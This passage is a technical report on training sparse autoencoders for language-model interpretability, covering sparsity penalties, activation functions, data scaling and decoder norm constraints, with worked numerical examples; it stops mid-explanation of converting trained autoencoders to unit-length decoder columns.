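# Sparsity penalty schedules and decoder norm constraints in training sparse autoencoders

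## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its loss trades off

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can examine one at a time. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of a word), each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. The sparse autoencoder rewrites one such vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns from many millions of examples.

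### Why the dictionary has more directions than the layer has dimensions

A single neuron, meaning one number in the vector, is the simplest unit to examine, but it often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called "polysemantic", and an observer learns little from knowing that one of them is active.

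One hypothesised cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). A feature here is a property that the studied model represents, such as "this text is in French". A layer with n neurons can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions. If the model represents more features than that, some of their directions overlap, and measuring along one feature's direction also picks up signal from the features that overlap with it. This does little harm as long as features are rare, because few of them are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because perpendicular feature directions also produce them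 when those directions do not line up with the neuron axes.

If superposition is the right picture, methods that return at most n components, such as principal component analysis, have too few to give each feature its own, so the dictionary needs more than n directions. But with 16,384 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space, infinitely many weighted sums reproduce the same vector, and only the requirement that most weights be zero narrows the choice. Finding the sparsest sum exactly is a hard search problem. There are more than 10^146 ways to pick 50 directions out of 16,384.

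Researchers applied dictionary learning to natural images in the 1990s, before it was used on language models, and compared the resulting directions with cells in the visual cortex. The classical methods run a separate optimisation for every input, which does not scale to modern language models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A sparse autoencoder replaces that optimisation with one pass through a learned encoder. Bricken and colleagues also chose it because an iterative solver might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas a sparse autoencoder has about the same computing power as one of the model's own layers.

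In this report, "latents" means the hidden units of the autoencoder. Many papers call them features, but Shi and colleagues keep the two terms separate because investigators hope to find out whether a given latent matches a feature of the model.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation vector of dimension n, and let m be the number of latents. The encoder computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

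Here W_enc is an m × n matrix, b_enc is a vector of m biases, and σ is an activation function that sets most entries to zero and never outputs a negative value. The vector inside the brackets contains the pre-activations, one for each latent. The output f(x), called the code, contains the m latent activations f_1, …, f_m. Latent i is active on x when f_i is greater than zero.

The decoder turns the code back into a vector of the original size:

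x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

W_dec has n rows and m columns, and its i-th column d_i is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction x̂. The vector b_dec is an offset that is the same for every input. Some recipes, including that of Bricken and colleagues, subtract b_dec from x before encoding. This changes training but not which functions the autoencoder can express, since changing b_enc can have the same effect as the subtraction.

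The loss on one input is

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂ across all n coordinates. S grows as the code becomes less sparse, and the sparsity coefficient λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of S relative to the error. Each training step averages L over a batch of inputs, computes the gradient of that average with respect to all the weights and biases, and adjusts them slightly in the direction opposite the gradient. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

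A useful λ is above zero, since otherwise nothing limits the number of active latents. It also can't be too large, because the loss is then lowest when no latents are active and the autoencoder outputs b_dec for every input.

### L0 and L1

L0 is the number of active latents, meaning nonzero entries in f(x). Papers usually report its mean over many inputs. L1 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which is f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m for a code without negative values. A code with one latent at 5 and a code with five latents at 1 both have an L1 of 5, but the first has an L0 of 1 and the second has an L0 of 5.

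Gradient descent cannot use L0 as S, even though L0 is the quantity people care about. If an activation falls from 5 to 4.9, L0 does not change, so its derivative there is zero. L0 changes only when an activation reaches zero, where it jumps by one and has no derivative. Since its gradient is zero almost everywhere, L0 would add nothing to any update, however large λ is. Barez and colleagues give this as the reason the standard sparse autoencoder uses L1.

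The L1 penalty has the same gradient, λ, for every active latent, whatever its size. Each training step therefore pushes all active latents down equally, and those that contribute little to the reconstruction reach zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao et al. (2024) call L1 an imperfect approximation of L0, since it also pushes down latents that should stay active.

### A worked example

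In this example, the input is x = (3.8, 3.4), both decoder biases are zero, and the dictionary has three columns of length one: d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1) and d_3 = (0.6, 0.8). Code A uses the first and third columns, and code B uses only the third. The sparsity term is L1.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (f_1, f_2, f_3) | (1.25, 0, 4.25) | (0, 0, 5) |
| Reconstruction | (3.8, 3.4) | (3, 4) |
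| Squared error | 0 | 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Loss at λ = 1 | 0 + 5.5 = 5.5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Loss at λ = 4 | 0 + 22 = 22 | 1 + 20 = 21 |

The exact code has the lower loss at λ = 1, but the shorter code, B, has the lower loss at λ = 4 despite its squared error of 1. The losses are equal at λ = 2, where code B's L1 norm, which is smaller by 0.5, reduces the penalty by 1 and offsets that error.

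The first two columns could also rebuild x exactly, with activations of 3.8 and 3.4. These sum to 7.2, so this code has a higher loss than code A at every positive λ, although both have an L0 of 2. If the sparsity term were L0, the losses of A and B would be 2λ and 1 + λ, which are equal at λ = 1. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which penalty it multiplies.

This example shows two weaknesses of the L1 loss, each covered in its own section. First, doubling the length of d_3 would let code B use an activation of 2.5 instead of 5, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The second weakness is shrinkage. At λ = 4, reducing code B's activation from 5 to 3 lowers its loss from 21 to 17 even though the reconstruction gets worse.

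### Four activation functions

The activation function σ determines which pre-activations pass through unchanged and which are set to zero. ReLU, the oldest choice, keeps all positive values. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold θ_i and keeps only values above it. TopK keeps the k largest values on each input. BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest values across a batch of B inputs, so k is the average number of latents used per input, and a single input may use more or fewer.

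The worked example shows how the activation functions differ. Suppose the encoder rows equal the decoder columns and b_enc is zero. The pre-activations for x are then 3.8, 3.4 and 5. All three are positive because the columns overlap, so ReLU leaves all three latents active. Biases of −4 would switch off the first two, but they would also cut the third from 5 to 1. JumpReLU with thresholds of 4 and TopK with k = 1 both output (0, 0, 5), which is code B. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) motivates JumpReLU with a similar toy model, in which the threshold determines whether a latent is active without changing the size of its activation.

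ReLU is usually paired with an L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, and because the loss gives the thresholds no gradient, they use a substitute gradient. TopK and BatchTopK need no sparsity term because they set the number of active latents directly. With BatchTopK, the code for an input depends on the other inputs in the batch. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, remove this dependence after training by switching to a single fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging each batch's smallest surviving activation over several batches.

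### The frontier and dead latents

In the worked example, the lowest squared error for the input is 26 with no active latents, 1 with one, and 0 with two. Researchers plot the lowest error at each level of sparsity for whole training methods too, and call the curve the sparsity–reconstruction frontier. They fix the method and the number of latents, train one autoencoder for each of several values of λ (or k), and plot each one's mean L0 against its reconstruction quality. By this measure, one method is better than another if it has less error at the same L0.

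Two measures of reconstruction quality are common. The first is the mean squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average. The second is how much the language model's prediction loss rises when x̂ replaces x in the forward pass. The training loss can't be used to compare reconstruction quality across settings, because it changes with λ even when the code stays the same. Code A, for example, has a loss of 5.5 at one λ and 22 at another. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) also warns that losses with different L1 coefficients are not comparable.

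A good position on the frontier does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case in which an autoencoder with unlimited latents and k = 1 could assign a latent to every point in the space, and would reconstruct perfectly while revealing no structure. A larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach, so a comparison is fair only between runs with the same number of latents.

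A dictionary may also use fewer latents than it contains, because some are dead, meaning they never or almost never activate. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues count it as dead if it activates less than once per 10 million tokens. With ReLU, a latent that is inactive on every input receives no gradient for its encoder row or decoder column, so ordinary training cannot directly revive it. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes dead latents as wasted capacity. Some training recipes periodically reset them, and others add a third loss term that trains them to predict the error left by the live latents.

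### The example run

One training run serves as the example throughout. The activations have dimension n = 2,304, so √n = 48. The autoencoder has 16,384 latents, about seven per dimension, and roughly 75.5 million parameters, almost all in the encoder and decoder matrices. Each step uses a batch of 4,096 activation vectors, one per token, and training lasts 120,000 steps, or about 490 million tokens. A latent that is inactive for 10 million tokens has been inactive for about 2,440 steps, or 2% of the run. Under BatchTopK with k = 64, each batch would keep 262,144 of about 67 million activations.

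These figures are typical. Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, with the same number of latents and batch size, and used one billion tokens. Anthropic gives 200,000 steps as a reasonable default, with batches of 2,048 or 4,096, for a total of about 410 or 820 million tokens.

Setting up this run starts with fixing the scale of the data and the norm of the decoder columns, because both change the effect of a given λ. The next choice is how λ increases. It may start at zero and take anywhere from a small fraction of the 120,000 steps to all of them to reach its final value. The penalty can then be L1 or a function that penalizes large activations less. If the latents have thresholds, those need a training rule. Getting a particular L0 requires either searching for the λ that produces it or building the target into the training. Comparing finished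 runs comes last and depends on all the earlier choices.

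## Scaling the data and keeping decoder columns at unit length

Activations have no natural unit. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that the norm of the activations (the length of the vector) can vary over multiple orders of magnitude between layers and between sites within a layer. Their paper accompanies a release of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. A value of λ that gives a useful code at one layer may switch off every latent at another. Training recipes therefore multiply all the activations by one constant before training.

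### Two conventions for the data

Anthropic chooses the scaling constant so that the mean norm is √n, which is 48 in the example run. The average squared value of a single coordinate is then about 1. This is intended to make a given λ have the same effect in transformers of different sizes. An Anthropic update from January 2025 in the Transformer Circuits Thread keeps the rule for the same reason.

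Google DeepMind's researchers instead scale the data to a mean squared norm of 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues do this so that they can use the same settings across models, layers and sites, and Lieberum and colleagues follow them.

Gao and colleagues normalize each activation vector separately. They subtract the mean of the vector's coordinates and then divide the result by its norm, so every input has length one. Errors on large and small vectors then count equally, whereas scaling all vectors by a single constant lets the large ones dominate the squared error. But the reconstruction no longer contains the original norm, so anyone putting the reconstruction back into the language model has to restore the norm separately for each token.

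### Converting settings between scales

Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs x as x̂, and the data are then multiplied by s. Keep both weight matrices and multiply the biases, and any thresholds, by s. Every pre-activation grows by a factor of s, the same latents stay active, and the reconstruction becomes s x̂. With an L1 coefficient λ′, the loss is

‖s x − s x̂‖² + λ′ s (f_1 + … + f_m) = s² [ ‖x − x̂‖² + (λ′/s)(f_1 + … + f_m) ]

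The factor s² in front does not change which parameters minimise the loss. The new problem therefore has the same solutions as the old one when λ′ = sλ. An L0 penalty counts latents, and the count does not grow with the data:

s² ‖x − x̂‖² + λ′ L0 = s² [ ‖x − x̂‖² + (λ′/s²) L0 ]

Here the coefficient must be multiplied by s². Thresholds and bandwidths are in the same units as the pre-activations, so they are multiplied by s. TopK's k stays the same, because multiplying all pre-activations by the same positive number does not change their order.

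For the example run, s = 48 converts from the DeepMind scale to the Anthropic scale:

| Setting | Mean squared norm 1 | Mean norm 48 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 coefficient | 0.104 | 5 | 48 |
| L0 coefficient | 0.00217 | 5 | 2,304 |
| Threshold | 0.001 | 0.048 | 48 |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 0.048 | 48 |
| k | 64 | 64 | 1 |

The 5 in the L1 row is Anthropic's default, and the values of 0.001 are DeepMind's starting threshold and bandwidth.

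The conversion assumes that the squared error is summed over coordinates. If the code averages over the 2,304 coordinates instead, the error is 2,304 times smaller, so λ must also be divided by 2,304.

A factor of 48 is also slightly too low, because one convention fixes the mean norm and the other fixes the mean squared norm, whose square root is never below the mean norm. If norms vary with a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, the right factor is about 49, and the L0 factor is about 2,396. Outliers can raise the factor more, to about 86 if one vector in 1,000 is 50 times longer than the rest. Lieberum and colleagues exclude activations from padding and from beginning- and end-of-text tokens, which keeps any unusual norms at those positions out of the average.

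Copying λ without converting it can ruin a run. Take b_dec = 0 and a decoder column of length one. If latent i alone is active with activation f, the loss is

‖x‖² − 2f (d_i · x) + f² + λf

The slope of the loss with respect to a latent's activation f, at f = 0, is λ − 2 d_i · x. Since d_i has unit length, d_i · x cannot exceed ‖x‖, so no latent lowers the loss on an input whose norm is below λ/2. At λ = 5 that limit is 2.5. When the mean squared norm is 1, at most 16% of inputs can exceed it, so for at least 84% of inputs the best code has no active latents. Conversely, using λ = 0.104 on data of norm 48 makes the penalty 48 times too weak and leaves far too many latents active.

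With a fixed λ and an unnormalised squared error, multiplying the data by s has the same effect as dividing λ by s, so the L1 penalty weakens relative to the error as input norms grow. This contradicts the claim in the forum post *normalizing sparse autoencoders* that the penalty's suppression of activations should in theory be more evident for inputs with high norms.

### What a common scale does not settle

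Even when the data are scaled the same way, the same λ can give L0 values that differ by a factor of two or three between sites. Anthropic lists results for three sites in small models, all with 131,072 latents and 200,000 training steps. At λ = 5, mean L0 was 38.7 on the MLP layer of a one-layer model, 69.9 on an MLP layer of a four-layer model, and 33.2 on the four-layer model's residual stream (the running sum to which every layer adds its output). At λ = 10, the values were 20.1, 26.5 and 8.7, respectively.

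The conventions also differ in what they hold fixed as models widen. A constant λ of 5 at mean norm √n corresponds, on data of norm 1, to 0.22 for n = 512, 0.10 for n = 2,304 and 0.05 for n = 9,216. Suppose each activation is a sum of K perpendicular features of equal size a. Its squared norm is then Ka², so at norm √n, a equals √(n/K). If K grows in proportion to n, a stays constant and Anthropic's rule carries λ over correctly. If K is the same in every model, a grows with √n and the DeepMind rule works better. In either case, a λ taken from another model is only a starting point for tuning.

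The optimiser is nearly indifferent to the scale, but not entirely. All these recipes use Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Multiplying the data by 48 multiplies the gradients of the two matrices by 2,304, and Adam's division cancels this. Three settings escape the cancellation:

- Adam adds a small constant to the denominator. Gao and colleagues found that averaging over the batch can make gradients so small that this constant matters, and they lowered it to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many of their experiments.
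- Anthropic clips the norm of the gradient at 1. On data of norm 1, the same training state produces a much smaller gradient, and clipping would rarely take effect.
- Biases have to become s times larger, but Adam's steps do not. In theory the learning rate of the decoder bias should grow with the norm of the data, according to Gao and colleagues, although in practice they found that a very wide range of values made little difference.

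After training, dividing the biases and thresholds by s produces an autoencoder that accepts raw activations. Lieberum and colleagues rescale their trained parameters for this purpose, so Gemma Scope users do not have to normalise activations.

### The rescaling loophole

With the data fixed, the length of the decoder columns is still free, and an L1 penalty is useless until something controls it. Let w_i be latent i's encoder row and b_i its encoder bias. For any c > 0, make three replacements:

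w_i → w_i / c,  b_i → b_i / c,  d_i → c d_i

Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the activation changes from f_i to f_i / c. The latent's contribution to the reconstruction is unchanged, since (f_i / c)(c d_i) = f_i d_i. The latent is active on the same inputs, but its L1 penalty falls from λf_i to λf_i / c. Doubling d_3 in the earlier worked example was the case c = 2.

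Applying this rescaling to every latent with ever larger c shrinks the whole penalty towards zero without changing the reconstruction or L0. The loss then has no minimum and only approaches the value it would have without a penalty. Once the penalty is negligible, it no longer keeps the code sparse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe this as a failure of the L1 penalty to be invariant under reparameterisation.

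Gradient descent readily lengthens decoder columns when their norms are unconstrained. For a single latent with a unit column, shrinkage leaves the activation λ/2 below the value that would reconstruct best, so a component of the input of length λ/2 along d_i stays unexplained. The gradient of the squared error with respect to d_i is −2f_i(x − x̂), so a descent step lengthens the column and reduces this error. The slope of the loss with respect to the column's length is −λf_i, which is negative whenever the latent is active.

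At Anthropic's default learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, an Adam step typically moves each coordinate by no more than about that amount. A decoder column in the example run has 2,304 coordinates, so its length changes by at most about √2,304 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.0024 per step. If it grew steadily at that rate, a unit-length column could double in length in about 420 of the run's 120,000 steps.

### Holding the columns at length one

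The usual remedy is to fix every column's length at one. This also makes activations comparable across latents, because an f_i of 5 adds a vector of length 5 whichever latent it belongs to. Stevens gives this comparability as the benefit in practical training notes, since a latent with a much shorter column would need a much larger activation to add a vector of the same length.

Lieberum and colleagues initialise the columns at length one and then keep them there with the following procedure, in which g_i is the gradient of the batch loss with respect to d_i:

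1. Remove the part of the gradient that is parallel to the column: g_i ← g_i − (g_i · d_i) d_i.
2. Give the result to Adam and take the step.
3. Divide the column by its new length: d_i ← d_i / ‖d_i‖.

For example, if a decoder column is d = (0.6, 0.8) and its gradient is g = (1, 2), their dot product is 2.2. The part of g parallel to d is (1.32, 1.76), and the perpendicular remainder is (−0.32, 0.24). A plain gradient descent step using only the remainder, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves d to (0.632, 0.776), which has length 1.0008. Rescaling to unit length gives (0.6315, 0.7754).

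The last step is necessary even though the gradient is perpendicular to the column, because any perpendicular update lengthens the column slightly, here to 1.0008. Adam adds to the drift because its updates include momentum from earlier gradients and so don't follow the current gradient exactly, according to the documentation for the AI Safety Foundation's *Linear layer with unit norm weights*.

The procedure adds little computation. The decoder of the example run has about 37.7 million entries, and the procedure passes over them a few times per step, while the forward and backward passes use each entry for all 4,096 inputs in the batch. The orientation of the matrix is easy to get wrong. Stevens stores one latent per row, so the code there normalises rows. The same line applied to an n × m matrix would normalise the wrong vectors without raising an error.

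### Why Adam needs the projection

With plain gradient descent, skipping the projection would do little harm. In the numerical example, the unprojected step gives (0.5, 0.6), which rescales to (0.640, 0.768). The column turns in the same direction as it does with the projection, but somewhat further, because the parallel part of the step shortens it before the rescaling.

Adam is different because it keeps running averages of each coordinate's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Under an L1 penalty, the loss always favours a longer decoder column, so the gradient has a component parallel to the column whenever the latent is active. Rescaling undoes the lengthening after every step, so this component persists and builds up in both averages.

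The part of the gradient parallel to a decoder column d also enters Adam's average of squared gradients. There it inflates the denominator of the update, most of all for coordinates where d_i is large, and so shrinks the useful steps perpendicular to d. It can also turn the column in a direction that the loss does not favour. Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) and every gradient is exactly −d, which favours a longer column but no change in its direction. Adam divides each coordinate by its own typical size, so the step points along (1, 1) instead of (0.6, 0.8). With a learning rate of 0.01, the column moves to (0.61, 0.81) and, after rescaling, to about (0.602, 0.799). If this continued, the column would end up on the diagonal. Removing the parallel part before Adam updates its averages prevents this, because the gradient that enters them is then zero.

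Gao and colleagues say they use the projection because of how Adam interacts with the normalisation. The DeepMind recipes turn off Adam's running average of the gradient (β₁ = 0) but keep its running average of squared gradients. Dividing by the square root of that second average can still distort the update, and Lieberum and colleagues keep the projection.

### Earlier forms of the constraint

Sparse coding had this loophole before sparse autoencoders existed. In their 1990s work on natural images, Bruno Olshausen and David Field adjusted the length of each dictionary direction during learning so that its coefficient kept a chosen variance. This stops the directions from growing without limit but does not set their length to one. Julien Mairal and colleagues, in *Online Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* (2009), limited each direction to a length of at most one.

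Under an L1 penalty, requiring decoder columns to have length at most one leads to the same solutions as requiring length exactly one. If a column has length r < 1 and its latent is active on some input, multiplying the column by 1/r and the latent's activations by r gives the column length one and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. It also multiplies the latent's L1 penalty by r, which lowers the loss. A shorter column therefore cannot be part of an optimal solution unless its latent is dead. The inequality is convenient because the set of vectors of length at most one is convex, unlike the set of vectors of length exactly one.

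Bricken and colleagues define each feature direction as a unit vector. Gemma Scope and a paper by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI both credit them for how the gradient is handled.

### Whether L0 and TopK need the constraint

An L0 penalty counts active latents, regardless of how large their activations are. If a JumpReLU latent's encoder row, bias and threshold are divided by c and its decoder column is multiplied by c, the latent is active on the same inputs and the reconstruction is unchanged. The loss therefore stays the same, so the penalty doesn't push the decoder columns to grow.

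Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their JumpReLU autoencoders with unit-length decoder columns, but they add in a footnote that they later dropped the constraint and saw no change in the curves of reconstruction fidelity against sparsity. They say they have not fully explored the consequences. Dropping the constraint could still affect the number of dead latents or how interpretable the latents are, which these curves don't measure.

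The constraint probably has some effect on training, because the equivalence applies to the loss and not to the optimiser's path. An Adam step of a given size turns a column of length c about 1/c as much as it turns a unit column. The substitute gradient for the threshold also depends on scale, because a fixed bandwidth ε acts like a bandwidth of cε for a latent whose pre-activations have shrunk by a factor of c. The Gemma Scope autoencoders, which are JumpReLU models with an L0 penalty, keep the constraint throughout training.

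TopK has no penalty that rescaling could reduce either, but column length still matters because TopK compares latents with one another, and rescaling a single latent can change its rank. In the previous section's example, the pre-activations were 3.8, 3.4 and 5, and k = 1 selected the third latent with a squared error of 1. Doubling d_3 and halving its encoder row lowers the third pre-activation to 2.5. TopK then selects the first latent, and the squared error rises to 3.4² = 11.56. In general, rescaling preserves the selection only if all latents are rescaled by the same c. With unit columns, TopK ranks latents by the size of their contributions. Ranking by f_i times the length of d_i would do the same with free lengths. BatchTopK has the same issue, since it compares activations across latents as well as across inputs.

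Gao and colleagues follow Bricken and colleagues in normalising the decoder columns of their TopK autoencoders at initialisation and after every training step. They give Adam as the reason for the accompanying projection. Normalising the columns is sound for the ranking, but their choice to do so is not evidence that TopK training fails without normalisation.

### What training libraries do

Current libraries have different defaults. The AI Safety Foundation's decoder layer implements the hard constraint with a hook that removes the part of the gradient parallel to each decoder column and a separate function that the training loop must call after each step. OpenMOSS's *train saes*, a guide to another library, recommends searching for the initial encoder and decoder scale that gives the lowest initial reconstruction error. This sets the starting scale but does not by itself constrain column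 lengths later in training.

SAELens, an open-source library for training and loading sparse autoencoders, removed its decoder-normalisation option in version 6. Its L1 loss now always multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder column, which the migration guide calls "always the right thing to do". Users who want the older unit-norm L1 recipe have to add it themselves.

Data scaling remains an explicit setting. In SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the full sample run with an L1 penalty and both JumpReLU examples switch on activation normalisation, while the TopK and BatchTopK examples leave it out. This is consistent with the conversion rules, since λ, θ and ε depend on the scale of the data and k does not. Differences in scale also explain much of the apparent disagreement over bandwidths. SAELens raised its default from 0.001 to 0.05 to make JumpReLU training more responsive.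 For n = 2,304 and data of mean norm 48, a bandwidth of 0.05 corresponds to 0.00104 on the DeepMind scale, almost exactly the value Google DeepMind uses.

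## Weighting the penalty by decoder length

Fixing every decoder column at length one closes the rescaling loophole by taking the lengths away from the optimiser. The alternative leaves the lengths free and charges for them. Anthropic made this switch in April 2024, with the loss

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1‖d_1‖ + f_2‖d_2‖ + … + f_m‖d_m‖)

The product f_i‖d_i‖ is the length of the vector that latent i adds to the reconstruction. Dividing f_i by c and multiplying d_i by c does not change this product, so the rescaling no longer lowers the loss. In the earlier worked example, doubling d_3 halved code B's L1 penalty, but the norm-weighted penalty stays at 5 (5 × 1 before the change and 2.5 × 2 after). Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the norm-weighted penalty the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty.

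### The optimum stays where it was

For a given λ, the norm-weighted loss and the L1 loss with unit columns have the same best solutions, in the sense that the best autoencoders compute the same function from x to x̂. The proof goes in both directions:

1. Take any autoencoder whose columns all have nonzero length, and rescale each latent with c = 1/‖d_i‖. Every column now has length one and every activation is f_i‖d_i‖. The reconstruction and the norm-weighted loss stay the same, and with unit columns the norm-weighted loss is the ordinary L1 loss.
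2. Take any autoencoder with unit columns. Its L1 loss already equals its norm-weighted loss, because every ‖d_i‖ is 1.

Each method can therefore represent any function the other can, at the same loss. A latent whose decoder column has length zero adds nothing to the reconstruction or the penalty, so a dead latent with a unit column can replace it. The equivalence also holds for local minima among autoencoders with nonzero columns. The rescaling in step 1 is continuous, so small changes to one autoencoder correspond to small changes to the other.

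The same λ therefore works in both recipes, and their losses on the same data are directly comparable. The proof also holds for any other penalty computed from the products f_i‖d_i‖, including the tanh penalty that Anthropic adopted later. A norm-weighted L1 penalty cannot reduce shrinkage at the optimum or offer a better optimum, so if it produces better autoencoders, the improvement must come from how training approaches the optimum.

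### How free lengths change training

Under an unweighted L1 penalty, the loss falls at a rate of λf_i as a unit decoder column lengthens, and the norm constraint has to undo this lengthening after every step. The norm-weighted penalty adds a slope of +λf_i with respect to length, which exactly cancels the decrease. Training can therefore use an ordinary Adam loop without the projection or renormalisation described earlier.

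The cancellation depends on the gradient flowing through ‖d_i‖. If the code treats the length as a constant in the backward pass, only the reconstruction error contributes to the column's gradient, and training again pushes the columns to grow longer. The reported loss would still look correct, since the penalty's value accounts for the length.

The other difference is that lengths can now vary between latents and over time. Plain gradient descent restricts this variation. Let w and b be a latent's encoder weights and bias, and d its decoder column. The loss does not change when w and b are divided by c and d is multiplied by c, so its derivative with respect to c is zero. At c = 1 this gives

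d · ∇_d L − w · ∇_w L − b ∂L/∂b = 0

Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, each parameter changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. The rate of change of ‖d‖² − ‖w‖² − b² is then −2 times the left-hand side, which is zero, so this quantity stays constant for each latent throughout training, even while λ rises during a warmup. With an unconstrained L1 penalty, the loophole would make it grow at a rate of 2λ times the latent's mean activation.

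Anthropic initialises the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and sets the encoder biases to zero, so the conserved quantity starts at zero for every latent. Under gradient flow, ‖d‖² would then always equal ‖w‖² + b². Let v = ‖d‖w and a = ‖d‖b be the encoder row and bias after rescaling the column to length one. Substituting them gives

‖d‖⁴ = ‖v‖² + a²

A latent with ‖v‖ = 1 and no bias ends up with a decoder column of length 1, while a latent with the same ‖v‖ and a bias of a = −4 ends up with a column of length 2.03. So a longer column does not mean a more important latent, and only the product f_i‖d_i‖ is comparable across latents.

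If the encoder and decoder start at different lengths, the imbalance persists. For example, if the encoder row starts at length 1 and the decoder column at 0.1, the conserved quantity is −0.99. A latent that ends with ‖v‖ = 1 and no bias then has a decoder column of length 0.79 instead of 1.

### Starting length under Adam

Adam does not conserve this quantity because it rescales each coordinate's gradient separately, so the changes in the two squared lengths no longer cancel. The column's starting length still matters because it determines how far a given step turns the column.

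In the example run, an Adam step of the maximum length, 0.0024, perpendicular to a column turns it by 0.14 degrees if the column has length 1 and by 1.4 degrees if it has length 0.1. With plain gradient descent, the shorter column would turn 100 times as far as the longer one if their latents computed the same function, because its gradient would also be ten times larger. Adam removes the factor of ten that comes from the gradient but not the one that comes from the length.

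Short columns therefore change direction quickly early in training and more slowly as they lengthen, as if each latent had its own decaying learning rate. A unit-norm constraint prevents this. The fast phase can be brief, since a column needs only about 375 steps at full speed to grow from 0.1 to 1. Giving unit-norm columns a higher learning rate for the first few hundred steps would test how much of the difference comes from this effect.

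A short start also keeps the initial reconstruction from overshooting. With zero biases and random directions, about half of all latents are active on any input. If encoder rows and decoder columns both start at length ℓ, the expected reconstruction is αx, where α = mℓ²/(2n). The expected squared error, as a fraction of ‖x‖², is approximately

(1 − α)² + α² (2n/m)

The second term comes from the random parts of the columns, which don't cancel completely. For the example run, the formula gives these values:

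| Starting length ℓ | Largest turn per Adam step | Initial error relative to ‖x‖² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7° | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 1.4° | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.46° | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.14° | 10.1 |

An autoencoder that outputs zero has a relative error of 1. Starting at length 1 gives about ten times that error, and early training has to suppress thousands of overlapping latents. This is a reason not to start at 1 for a ReLU autoencoder of this size, but it does not make 0.3 the best choice, since initial error is a poor guide to the quality of the finished dictionary.

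Anthropic uses starting lengths between 0.05 and 1, chosen "in an unprincipled way" from n and m, and suggests 0.1 for most cases. In the same update, Anthropic warns that initial reconstruction loss rises with the number of latents and could become a problem in very large dictionaries. The formula explains this rise, because α is proportional to m. At a starting length of 0.1, raising the number of latents from 16,384 to about one million increases the relative error from 0.93 to 1.65.

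In January 2025 Anthropic changed the initialisation. Decoder entries are now drawn uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives columns a length of about 0.58. When the autoencoder reconstructs its own input, the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose multiplied by n/m, which is 0.14 in the example run. This factor offsets the growth of α with m.

### Evidence for the change

Anthropic believed that replacing the unit-norm constraint with the norm-weighted penalty was the most important change to its method since *Towards Monosemanticity*. At the end of training, fewer than 1% of latents were dead, meaning they had not activated in 10 million samples. Resampling, which periodically resets dead latents, did not improve loss under the new setup, and the team dropped it. The new setup worked with up to several million latents, whereas the older one often gave higher loss, many dead latents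 or many near-duplicates when the dictionary was large.

These results come from a whole training recipe, which also included the shared encoder–decoder initialization, a warmup of λ over the first 5% of steps, gradient clipping and a learning rate that fell to zero over the last 20%. Anthropic says it did not ablate every decision and that some parts could probably be simplified. The team generally favoured changes that lowered loss by at least 1% across a range of settings, or that simplified training at roughly equal loss. The old and new penalties give the same loss for the same function, so comparing them by loss is fair. The comparison does not show whether the latents became easier to interpret, and the team says it focused on the loss without addressing the fact that loss is not the real objective.

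Google DeepMind's experiments come closer to isolating the penalty's effect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated autoencoders with 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens, at three sites in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Gated autoencoders compute whether a latent is active separately from the size of its activation. In these experiments, they needed resampling to train well with the original L1 penalty, but not with a modified loss that used the norm-weighted penalty. The sparsity–reconstruction frontier was similar with both losses.

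The equivalence proof suggests that the two methods should reach a similar frontier if both train well. The better-supported benefits are therefore a simpler training loop and fewer dead latents. There is much less reason to expect lower error at the same L0 when the older recipe is already well tuned.

### Converting to unit columns after training

Free lengths make raw activations hard to compare, so Anthropic converts its trained autoencoders to unit columns before analysing them. First compute each length r_i = ‖d_i‖, then make these replacements:

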